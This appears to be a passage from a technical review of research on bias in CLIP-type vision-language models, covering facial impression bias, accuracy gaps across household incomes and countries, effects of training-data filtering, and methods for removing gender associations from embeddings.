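### Synthetic faces that differ in one attribute

Photographs of different groups can differ in many ways that nobody has labelled. If young people smile more in photographs, and CLIP places smiling faces closer to "friendly", then CLIP will also place young people's faces closer to "friendly", even if age itself has no effect.

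Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* by using 18,000 synthetic faces. They started from 100 random faces and used six versions of each: an Asian, a Black and a White man and woman, otherwise as alike as possible. Each version then varied in age, smile, lighting or head position, one attribute at a time. If editing the smile changed nothing else in an image, any change in the image's similarity to a text was caused by the smile. The dataset's creators checked the edits by collecting nine human judgments per attribute for each image, but Hausladen and colleagues still found small differences in brightness between the groups.

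The texts used adjectives from two psychological theories of how people judge one another, grouped into eight dimensions such as warmth, competence and conservative belief. For each adjective, the researchers subtracted the similarity with the same sentence without the adjective:

$$\Delta\cos=\cos(\text{image},\text{"a photo of a friendly person"})-\cos(\text{image},\text{"a photo of a person"})$$

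Smiling changed these scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender. Researchers who compare groups without controlling for expression can easily mistake a difference in smiling for a difference in how CLIP treats race.

When Black women frowned, their scores were the lowest of any group on seven of the eight dimensions. As they smiled more, their scores for warmth and competence rose more steeply than any other group's. Their competence scores went from the lowest of all groups when they smiled least to the highest when they smiled most.

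Facial expression affects CLIP's scores for Black women unusually strongly, but the pattern isn't a uniformly negative stereotype. One of the seven dimensions is made up of words such as "dishonest" and "threatening", so frowning Black women were also furthest from those words.

Black women's warmth scores fell from youth to middle age and then rose, while White women's rose and then fell. Competence scores fell with age for both groups of women, more steeply for Black women, and stayed roughly level for men.

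Hausladen and colleagues did not find these age patterns for Black women in two collections of real photographs, FairFace and UTKFace. They argue that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid them. The patterns could also be specific to the synthetic faces, although those faces gave similar results to the photographs on most of the study's standard bias measures. Either way, an effect that doesn't show up in ordinary photographs is unlikely to make much difference to an average over varied pictures. It could matter more for a generator that produces smiling faces for one group and serious faces for another.

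### Facial impressions in 43 models

These experiments all used one CLIP model. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 models: nine from OpenAI, 29 trained on LAION datasets of different sizes, and five with extra training on faces. They used 1,004 synthetic faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes, from hair colour to trustworthiness. For each attribute, they scored a face by its similarity to one description, such as "someone who is outgoing", minus its similarity to the opposite one, "someone who is shy". They then compared each model's ranking of the faces with the human ranking.

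Models trained on more data matched people's impressions better, up to a point:

- **From 80 million to about 400 million image-text pairs:** the match improved significantly, and by a large amount, on 17 of the 34 attributes.
- **From about 400 million to 2.3 billion:** most attributes showed no significant change. Trustworthiness and sexuality were exceptions, with effect sizes of 1.33 and 1.14.

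A closer match with people mostly means better recognition for hair colour, but for trustworthiness, which can't be seen in a face, it means that the model has learned a prejudice. The evidence for the second step is weaker. With 34 attributes and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

The models also matched human ratings best on attributes where the raters agreed with one another. The rank correlation between agreement and match was 0.73 for OpenAI's models and similar for the other two families. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns a bias to the extent that a society shares it. Part of the correlation is a statistical effect, though, because the average rating is noisier when raters disagree, which limits how closely any model can match it.

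### The choice of words and photographs

Some of the associations may come from the way the tests were built. Hausladen and colleagues found that, in their images, Asian women's faces had the highest similarity even to neutral sentences such as "a photo of a person", while Black men's faces had lower similarity. A single-category test doesn't correct for this. If Asian faces match most sentences about people better, they will also match "an immigrant to America" better. This could explain part of the strong effect in the American-identity study, but not the whole pattern, because White faces were still closer than Asian faces to "patriotic". Subtracting the similarity to a neutral sentence, as Hausladen and colleagues did, removes the problem.

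A single word in a description can also make a test result misleading. Wolfe and Caliskan tested the description "someone who treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" and found it much closer to Black faces than to White ones, with an effect size of 1.96. They relate this to the finding that people see White Americans as less egalitarian. But the description contains the word "races", and as Wolfe and colleagues point out in the 43-model study, CLIP can match a text by its separate words rather than by how they fit together. It may have matched Black faces with a word about race, without associating them with fairness. SLIP gave the opposite result, with the description closer to White faces.

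The significance tests don't cover this uncertainty, because they estimate whether other faces would give the same result but treat the words as fixed. A p-value below 0.001 for eight "we" words doesn't guarantee that eight different "we" words would give the same result.

Hausladen and colleagues also repeated the markedness test with the same CLIP model on three sets of images. The table shows the percentage of images for which the plain "person" label scored higher than a label naming race (first three rows) or gender (last two).

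| Group | FairFace, 2022 study | FairFace, 2024 study | UTKFace | Synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 47.9 | 54.1 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Black | 5.0 or less | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Asian | under 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Men | 26.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| Women | 15.2 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 6.6 |

Only the result for race was consistent across the image sets. In every set, white people were far more likely than others to get the plain label, though the size of the gap varied. The gender difference disappeared on FairFace and reversed on the synthetic faces. The 2024 study used only adults from three racial groups, but that can hardly explain a fall from 26.7% to zero. Different wording of the gender labels is a more likely cause.

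### Whether associations predict what a model does

An association in the embeddings matters for measuring generated images only if it affects researchers' results. The American-identity study includes an early comparison using BLIP, which can also answer questions about pictures. When asked whether the person in each portrait was an American, BLIP's output was "yes" for 96.7% of White, 68.5% of Black, 61.1% of Latino and 2.8% of Asian people.

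BLIP's embeddings also placed White faces closer to the "we" words than each of the other groups, so the test correctly predicted the direction of the bias but not its size. The effect was larger for Latino faces (0.65) than for Asian faces (0.51), yet BLIP labeled Latino people American about 20 times as often as Asian people. The two tests used differently trained versions of BLIP, which may explain some of the mismatch.

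Wolfe and Caliskan also used CLIP to steer an image generator, which changed a portrait step by step to increase its CLIP similarity with "an American person". Black people's skin became up to 35% brighter, compared with 20% for Latino, 16% for White and 13% for Asian people. Since White faces also became brighter, some of the change probably had nothing to do with race. A second run with a neutral text such as "a person" would have shown how much.

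In a third experiment, CLIP ranked an equal number of portraits from each of four groups by their similarity with "a photo of someone who lives in" a given US state. Each group's share of the top quarter correlated strongly with its census share across the states (0.75 to 0.90). Asian and Black people were generally over-represented compared with the population, and White people under-represented. This is consistent with the link between White and American, because the top quarter would be only about 25% White even if the ranking were random.

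The most systematic comparison is Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*. They compared association scores with search results in three models of this type, for men and women in three racial groups. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 portraits of Black women, they measured whether the embedding was closer to 25 very positive or 25 very negative words.
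2. The model retrieved the 500 texts most similar to the portrait from a collection built on about 20,000 words.
3. They averaged human ratings of how pleasant the retrieved words were.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between the association scores and these averages over the 1,000 portraits.

Other experiments used text queries to search for images, or measured which social groups appeared in the results. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation was 0.83 (standard deviation 0.10). The correlation tended to be higher in larger and better-performing models, and less robust for groups underrepresented in training data.

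A high correlation is partly expected, since the association score and the search results both come from the same cosine similarities. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial, because its strength differs between groups, but they acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality. In the example above, the correlation shows which portraits of Black women retrieve more negative words than others, but not how much more negative the results for Black women are than those for White men, which is the kind of difference that would distort a comparison between groups.

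Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies in which biases in the original embeddings had little or no consistent relation to a model's biases after further training for a particular task. Zero-shot labelling and CLIPScore use CLIP's similarity scores without further training, so they are more likely to carry these associations into a measurement than a classifier trained on CLIP's image features from labelled photographs.

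## CLIP's accuracy on objects and places across incomes and countries

The tests so far used pictures of people, but CLIP's accuracy is also unequal on objects and places. It recognises household items less reliably in photographs from poor homes, and some versions mistake landmarks in Iran or Brazil for similar ones in Canada.

### Household items in Dollar Street

The usual test set is Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday items from homes in 63 countries. Each photograph is labeled with a topic, such as "toothbrush", and the household's monthly income in US dollars, adjusted for local prices. Coverage is uneven, with 4,704 photographs from India and only 45 from Canada, all from one household. Most of the European households have above-average incomes, so the effects of income and region are hard to separate.

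*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) computed the cosine similarity between each photograph and a sentence naming its topic, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". It left out 19 subjective topics, such as "most loved item". The table shows the average similarity for each quarter of the photographs, with two OpenAI models and a larger one trained on LAION.

| Monthly income | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | LAION ViT-G/14 |
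|---|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

Most of the difference is between the poorest quarter and the rest. If CLIP scores generated images the way it scores these photographs, a generator that drew only rich households' stoves would score higher on "a photo of a stove" than one that also drew poor households' stoves.

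Nwatu and colleagues also ranked all the photographs by their similarity to each topic. For a topic with 100 photographs, they counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked were correct. ViT-B/32 missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter. For toilet paper, it found 7.3% of the poorest quarter's photographs and 86.5% of the richest quarter's. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were African countries with low average incomes. Guatemala had good results despite its low income.

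This ranking compares photographs from different homes, so poor households' photographs would rank lower if their similarity to every text were slightly lower, even if CLIP could still choose the right label for each. But the gap also appears when CLIP labels each photograph separately. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) measured how often the right label was among ViT-B/32's five best guesses, and found that this accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income households than for high-income ones.

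### Training with and without an English filter

OpenAI searched for training images using English words, and many later developers kept only images with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested what this filter does. They trained SigLIP models, which are like CLIP but have a slightly different loss, on three versions of a Google web dataset:

- only the pairs with English captions
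- pairs in all languages
- the same pairs in all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English

Each model processed 10 billion pairs in training, and the researchers trained three models on each version to measure random variation. Besides Dollar Street, they used three test sets with wide geographic coverage. GeoDE contains crowdsourced photographs of 40 kinds of objects from six world regions. The landmark set has 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and the pictures.

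The table shows the percentage of correct zero-shot labels. For COCO, a set of captioned photographs, it shows how often the model found the right caption for an image.

| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
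| COCO | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

All the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal, while the model trained on all languages identified both correctly.

On Dollar Street, accuracy changed more for poor households than on average. The English-only model correctly labelled 29.9% of photographs from homes with incomes under $200 a month and 62.4% from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Training on the translated global data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose most in regions such as Africa and South America and fell in Europe and North America. On MaRVL, however, accuracy did not clearly improve for the Tamil and Swahili concepts.

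The filter also affects the image encoder. Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings to predict the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, using up to 25 labelled examples per country. Its accuracy was 23.2% with the English-only model and 36.5% with the translated one. Differences between countries are therefore less clear in the English-only embeddings, which could affect diversity measures that use only image embeddings.

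### Why the filter raises ImageNet and COCO scores

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of photographs from a few Western countries, which models have to match with English labels or captions. English web pages contain many similar images and captions. When the number of training pairs is fixed, each pair in another language replaces an English one, so the model trains on fewer examples like those in the two benchmarks.

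A later experiment supports this explanation. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, trained CLIP models on web image-text pairs in more than 300 languages, with about 44% of the pairs in English. With the total held at 13 billion pairs, switching from English to worldwide data lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-H/14, the larger model they tested, from 80.4% to 79.5%. Accuracy rose to 81.3% when they raised the total to 29 billion, which restored the original number of English pairs. Even with the larger total, ViT-L/14, the largest size OpenAI used, was 0.7 points less accurate than with English data alone.

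Smaller models can avoid most of the loss too. Pouget and colleagues mixed five parts English data with one part translated global data. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.3%, almost the same as with English data alone, and accuracy on landmarks rose from 43.8% to 46.4%.

Developers who choose training data by ImageNet scores will tend to keep the English filter, since its harm shows up only in other tests. They also often use CLIP to discard pairs whose image and caption don't match well, which can pass CLIP's skew on to models trained on the remaining data. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared English pairs selected by OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with a random sample of English pairs of the same size. A model trained on the selected pairs was slightly better on ImageNet (76.1% against 75.7%) but worse on Dollar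 Street (48.6% against 50.6%) and landmarks (53.6% against 55.8%).

### Too few photographs from poor homes

One possible cause of the income gap is that training data contains few photographs like those from poor households. Nwatu and colleagues noted in 2023 that about 37% of the world's population had limited or no internet access. Web scraping misses these people's homes.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more data would help. They trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different pairs, repeating the smaller sets so that each model saw 100 billion pairs in total. For the largest model, going from 1 billion to 100 billion different pairs raised landmark accuracy from 52.0% to 61.2%. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose only from 50.0% to 52.6% overall, and from 32.3% to 34.1% for the poorest households.

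The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, so the proportion of pictures from poor homes stayed about the same. The experiment shows that more of the same web data barely helps, but a higher proportion of pictures from poor homes still might. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they increased the share of seven rare languages, including Bengali, Hindi and Swahili, from 0.8% to 7% of the data. Retrieval in those languages improved, but Dollar Street accuracy fell slightly at all three data sizes. This doesn't settle the question, because web pages in Hindi or Swahili don't necessarily show poor households.

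### Captions in other languages

The two global versions in *No Filter* differ only in the language of the captions, so comparing them isolates the effect of language. Adding the non-English pairs with their original captions raised Dollar Street accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the random variation between models. Translating the captions added 1.1 points. On landmarks, adding the pairs with their original captions raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and translating the captions added another 3.3.

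The images therefore seem to help more when their captions use the language of the test labels. Translation made almost no difference when the researchers used only the image embeddings to guess the country, which suggests the language barrier mainly affects how the model matches images to English words.

*Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2024) tested whether labels in the local language help NLLB-CLIP-SigLIP, a multilingual model that covers 201 languages, retrieve photographs from lower-income homes. In 35 of 39 countries, the model retrieved fewer of these photographs with translated labels than with English ones. This suggests that language is not the main problem, although some of the drop may be due to poor machine translation and the small amount of training text in many of these languages.

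Adding information to the English label worked better. When the label named a poor country, as in "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon", the model found on average 31.2% of the photographs from the poorest households, 9.7 percentage points more than with the plain label. The share it found from rich households fell by 22.5 points. The model could find many of the poor households' objects, but with the plain label it tended to find the versions in richer homes.

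Mentioning poverty explains only part of the increase. With OpenAI's ViT-B/32, adding "a poor country" or a similar phrase raised the share found in lower-income homes from 25.4% to 30.0%, but neutral additions such as "a home" raised it to 28.3%.

### Objects that look different

In Dollar Street, a poor household's "toilet paper" may be grass, leaves, newspaper or water. Nwatu and colleagues averaged CLIP's image embeddings by topic, country and income. The average embedding for toilets in poor Nigerian homes was closest to that for backyards in rich Chinese homes, and the average for beds in poor Malawian homes was closest to that for walls in rich French homes. The embeddings of different topics from poor homes were also often more similar to one another than to those of the same topics from rich homes.

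Gustafson and colleagues made the most detailed study of these differences. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 photographs with three typical examples of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour and lighting. They marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of the pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

Among the pictures that CLIP ViT-B/32 got wrong, three factors were more common than in the whole set. Texture was 88% more common, an object hidden behind something else 76%, and an object that looked too small 73%. In low-income homes, the errors were mostly associated with texture, hidden objects and dark lighting. Across models, accuracy fell about three times as much for the classes whose appearance varied most with income as for those that varied least, while image resolution explained almost nothing.

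These are correlations, and the "typical" examples were photographs that another model had classified correctly with high confidence. They probably looked like the pictures in that model's training data, so "different" partly means different from the pictures such models are trained on. One experiment tested the suspected cause directly, using a model trained to rely less on texture. That model classified 29.3% of the low-income pictures marked for texture correctly, compared with 25.2% for the standard version. But it was much weaker than CLIP, and the gain was small compared with the income gap.

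Some of the labels are also disputed. Annotators disagreed with the original label for 18.1% of the photographs. When Gustafson and colleagues showed these photographs to people in several countries, about half of the answers again rejected the label, and the rate was nearly the same whether or not the annotator came from the region in the picture. For photographs labeled "toilet paper", 88% of the answers rejected the label. A classifier that doesn't call a leaf "toilet paper" is wrong by Dollar Street's labels, but many people would agree with it.

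*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) compared text that gave only an object's name with text that also gave its function. With the name alone, CLIP's similarity scores rose with income. With the function added, the scores were almost level across incomes, and recall for the lower-income groups improved markedly. The photographs and the model stayed the same, so much of the gap in similarity scores depends on the choice of text. A shortage of training pictures could also contribute, since a model trained on many captioned pictures of pit latrines might match them to the word "toilet" alone.

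### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer worldwide models are much better at recognizing landmarks but hardly better at recognizing household items. Chuang and colleagues compared their models with mSigLIP, an earlier multilingual model from Google, and its successor SigLIP 2, whose training data is 90% English. The table gives the percentage of images each model labeled correctly.

| Model | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
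|---|---|---|---|
| mSigLIP | 45.3 | 36.0 | 94.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 95.2 |
| MetaCLIP 2, English, 13 billion pairs | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| MetaCLIP 2, worldwide, 13 billion pairs | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| MetaCLIP 2, worldwide, 29 billion pairs | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |

With 13 billion pairs, switching to worldwide data added 13 points on landmarks and nothing on Dollar Street, though Chuang and colleagues describe the switch as a significant improvement on these tests. A likely reason is that people often name landmarks in captions but rarely post captioned pictures of household objects such as stoves. The Dollar Street figures are lower than those in *No Filter*, probably because the test setups differ, so only figures within the table can be safely compared.

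Chuang and colleagues did not break down their results by income, but Wang and colleagues did. As the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion different pairs, the accuracy gap between the poorest and richest households fell from 32.5 to 29.0 points in their smallest model, rose from 29.7 to 30.4 in the middle-sized one, and stayed at about 32 in the largest. The income gap therefore shrank only in the smallest model, although Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces such disparities overall. The regional gap on GeoDE narrowed in all three models, from 3.6 to 2.7 points in the largest.

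The most recent result is similar. *STAMP* (2026) presents a method for predicting how well image models will do on unfamiliar data, and one of its tests uses 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. The models it rated highest were more accurate for every income group, but accuracy improved more on photographs from richer households. The sample starts at an income of $210 a month, so it leaves out the poorest quarter of Dollar Street, where CLIP does worst.

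## Where CLIP's social associations come from and whether they can be removed

OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, so outsiders can't count how often "engineer" appears with men or "nurse" with women. LAION-400M is a public dataset of about the same size, and several OpenCLIP models were trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in its images and compared the label counts with the associations in models trained on the dataset.

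LAION-400M may also have inherited some biases from an earlier CLIP model, which its makers used to filter the pairs.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

The researchers labelled gender in four steps:

1. An object detector called YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million boxes in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
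2. Three models that can answer questions about pictures labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear".
3. The researchers chose 25,000 boxes for each label, almost all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier. They built it from SigLIP, which is itself a CLIP-type model.
4. The classifier labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

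For race and ethnicity, they first searched for captions containing country names or ethnic terms. A box entered the training set only if all three models gave it the category the caption suggested. Of the candidates for "Black", 33.5% met this condition, compared with only 2.7% for "Latino".

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier detected no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

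### Crime-related and negative captions

To study links with crime, Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share with crime-related words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
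| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people therefore appear with these words about three times as often as expected from their overall share. The captions don't necessarily call them criminals. The list includes "arrest", "prosecution" and "battery", so the person pictured could be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and some captions may not be about crime at all.

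Captions of men's pictures were also more often negative. Among captions that weren't neutral, a program that scores emotional tone rated 33% as negative for men and 21% for women. The rate was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. However, a hate-speech classifier gave higher scores to captions of women's pictures, partly because of pornographic content.

Girrbach and colleagues say their LAION counts confirm earlier findings about CLIP. The counts do agree with OpenAI's 2021 audit on gender, since the audit also found more crime-related labels for men. They match the audit poorly on race, because White and Indian faces received these labels most often in it. OpenAI trained its model on different data, so the LAION counts can't explain the audit's results.

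### How well the counts predict gender bias

The main result concerns words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the researchers calculated two numbers:

- **Bias in the data:** among images that show only women or only men and have the word in their caption, the share that show women.
- **Bias in CLIP:** the effect size in a single-category association test, which is positive if the word is closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

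Suppose "nurse" appears in the captions of 800 images of women and 200 images of men, so its bias in the data is 0.80. If CLIP also places "nurse" much closer to women than to men, and does the reverse for words like "sailor", the points for all the words will lie near a rising line.

The analysis covered 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another, each of which occurred in at least 100 captions. For the longer list, a linear fit explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between words when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. The trend held across 12 CLIP models, but it was weaker for the shorter list, which contains more general words such as adjectives.

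The study generated pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and compared the share of women in them with the share in the data. A linear fit between the two shares accounted for 64% of the variation for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. These figures are the basis for the study's statement that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60% to 70% of gender bias.

That percentage describes differences between words, and predictions for single words are still rough. If the line accounts for 64% of the variation, its typical error is 60% as large as the error from predicting the average for every word, because the square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6.

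The percentage also leaves out any shift that affects all words equally. Words that appear about equally often with men and women tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion generated mostly men even for many words that appear mostly with women in the data. The counts can therefore rank words well but underestimate a model's overall skew towards men, and that skew matters more than the ranking to a researcher counting people in generated images.

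Using curves instead of straight lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points, so most of the remaining variation has other causes. One may be indirect association. If "boardroom" often appears with "director", and "director" with men, CLIP may link "boardroom" with men even if few boardroom pictures show them. The training procedure could also strengthen or weaken associations in the data.

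For 59 crime-related words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between data and model was positive but low. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words occurred often enough with people who are not White.

The comparison does not prove that these captions caused the bias. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, yet the counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The counts may reflect stereotypes common to web captions generally. To establish the cause, researchers would need to change the balance of the data and retrain CLIP, which Girrbach and colleagues did not do.

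### How labelling errors could affect the result

Errors that occur equally often for every word and both genders would not change the 60% to 70% figure. With an error rate of 3%, a true share of 90% women would appear as 87.6% and a true share of 10% as 12.4%. All the points would move proportionally towards 50%, so the line would fit them just as well.

Errors that differ between words could change the figure in either direction. Errors unrelated to CLIP's biases would scatter the points and make the data look less predictive than they are. But the fit would look better if CLIP shared the classifier's errors. For example, if the classifier tends to label women in hard hats as men, "builder" would look more male in the data than it is, and CLIP might also place the word too close to men for the same reason. Shared errors are a real possibility because the classifier is a CLIP-type model,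 and the researchers saw it use clothing to assign a gender to people who were mostly hidden.

The checks suggest that outright gender errors are rare. The classifier was 97.2% accurate on held-out boxes, though these came from the clearer cases. The three labelling models had agreed on only about 73% of the original 3 million boxes. When people checked 648 images, they found that the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes chose a gender where they chose "unclear" or "mixed". That sample is too small to show whether errors cluster around particular words.

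Race labels are less certain, with about 87% accuracy on held-out boxes. The classifier labelled White people "unclear" more often than others, so their true share is probably higher than 28%. The crime figures for Middle Eastern people could also be too high. The training pictures for that category were selected using captions that named countries such as Iraq and Syria, so the classifier may have learned to treat scenes of conflict as a sign of Middle Eastern ethnicity.

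### Training data across 131 models

In a broader study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of training data predicts a model's bias better than its design does. They ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The models were trained on 26 datasets and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each test measured whether one group was closer than another to pleasant words or pictures.

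Which dataset a model was trained on made a statistically significant difference, but the dataset's size and the model's architecture and number of parameters did not. The table shows how much higher the average effect size was for models trained on other datasets than for those trained on CC12M, a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a general word for a person.

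| Training data | Increase in effect size |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 |
| WebLI | 0.39 |
| DataComp | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's data | 0.35 |
| LAION | 0.33 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 |

The DFN dataset consists of image-text pairs that a neural network selected as high-quality. Like the English-language filter, this selection improves results on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to increase social bias.

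Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks in the table. Eight of the 26 tests measure only whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. A model that recognises these things better will get a higher score without being more prejudiced against people. In these tests, the correlations between effect size and performance on 35 benchmark tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. For race and age, most correlations were not significant. For gender, two were negative, which means better models placed men closer to pleasant words than weaker models did.

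A higher effect size does not always mean more bias. When the tests compared pictures of people with words, which is closest to how researchers use CLIP on generated images, the average effects for race and age were negative, meaning that Black and older people were closer to the pleasant words. A rise in effect size could therefore bring a model closer to zero. The study gives good evidence that the choice of dataset matters, but it doesn't show that filtered datasets make CLIP more prejudiced in every respect.

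### Subtracting a gender direction

Retraining CLIP on different data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove associations from a finished model. The simplest is projection, which finds a direction in the embedding space that represents gender and removes each embedding's component along it.

Suppose the space had only two dimensions. The horizontal axis is gender, with men on the right and women on the left, and the vertical axis is how much something has to do with doctors. The numbers are invented.

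| Item | Original embedding | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a male doctor | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Picture of a female doctor | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Text "a photo of a doctor" | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1) |
| Text "a photo of a man" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The embedding of the text "a photo of a doctor" is closer to the man's picture (cosine similarity 0.94) than to the woman's (0.60). Projection sets an embedding's horizontal component to zero and scales what remains to length 1. If a researcher projects only the text embedding, its similarity with each picture becomes 0.80.

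For an embedding *e* and a gender direction *g* of length 1, the general formula is:

$$u=\frac{e-(e\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert e-(e\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

In CLIP's real space, which has hundreds of dimensions, a researcher first has to find *g*. One way is to subtract the embedding of "a photo of a female doctor" from that of "a photo of a male doctor". Another is to train a simple classifier to separate two sets of embeddings and use its weights as the direction. *IndicFairFace* (2026), a study of geographical bias in pictures of Indian people, uses the second method with phrases such as "An Indian person" and "A Pakistani person". It repeats the procedure because a single direction may not contain all the information about an attribute.

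### Removing only part of the direction

Projection can remove too much. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* that some older methods subtract everything in the embeddings of "male doctor" and "female doctor", including what the two share. In the example above, those two embeddings would span the whole plane, so nothing about doctors would remain.

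Their method removes part of the difference between the two and nothing else. A language model first writes several versions of each phrase, such as "a photo of a man doctor", and the method averages their embeddings. It then balances the gender component that stays in an embedding against the embedding's loss of similarity to its original version. A formula gives the point where each is the same fraction of its worst possible value, so the method needs no training or labelled pictures.

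For "a photo of a doctor" in the example, the method reduces the gender component from 0.28 to 0.11, and the new embedding is (0.11, 0.99). Under the formula, about 38% to 40% of the component remains whenever the original component is 0.6 or less, so the method weakens the association without removing it.

Lian and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's type of model, ViT-L/14. The table compares it with the original CLIP and an older projection method that changes only the texts. The F1 score measures accuracy by counting both missed images and false matches.

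| Test | Original CLIP | Older projection | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in FACET, F1 (%) | 70.8 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| Largest recall gap between men and women (points) | 49.8 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| Hair colour of celebrities, F1 (%) | 54.0 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Average recall gap between age and gender groups (points) | 45.0 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| Flickr30K, right picture in first five results (%) | 91.0 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
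| Flickr30K, over-representation of one gender (%) | 23 | 15 | 13 |
| COCO, right picture in first five results (%) | 83.8 | 74.5 | 81.1 |

The over-representation figures, converted from the study's logarithmic score, show how far the more common gender's share of the first 1,000 search results exceeded its share of the collection.

The new method reduces accuracy much less than the older one and makes search results clearly more balanced, but it had a much smaller effect on bias in labelling. On FACET, a set of photographs of people labelled by occupation, CLIP's recall still differed by 47.5 points between men and women for the occupation with the largest gap. The mathematical guarantee covers only the similarity between old and new embeddings, not accuracy, which fell by 2.7 points on COCO.

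The researchers also used the method on the text embeddings that guide Stable Diffusion 2.1. Across 34 occupations, the average parity gap between men and women in the pictures fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when another model, BLIP-2, labelled the pictures. For five of the most unbalanced occupations, where people labelled the pictures, the gap fell from 0.41 to 0.20.

The average CLIPScore for prompts that named a gender fell from 32.8 to 24.2. But for five of the lowest-scoring prompts, the pictures matched the requested gender 74.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% before. The pictures may have become worse in ways the gender check didn't cover.

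### Attention heads that carry gender

Another approach is to find the parts of CLIP that carry an association. Each layer of CLIP's image encoder contains attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture. The final embedding is largely the sum of contributions from these heads and other components, so researchers can change one head's contribution and see which labels change.

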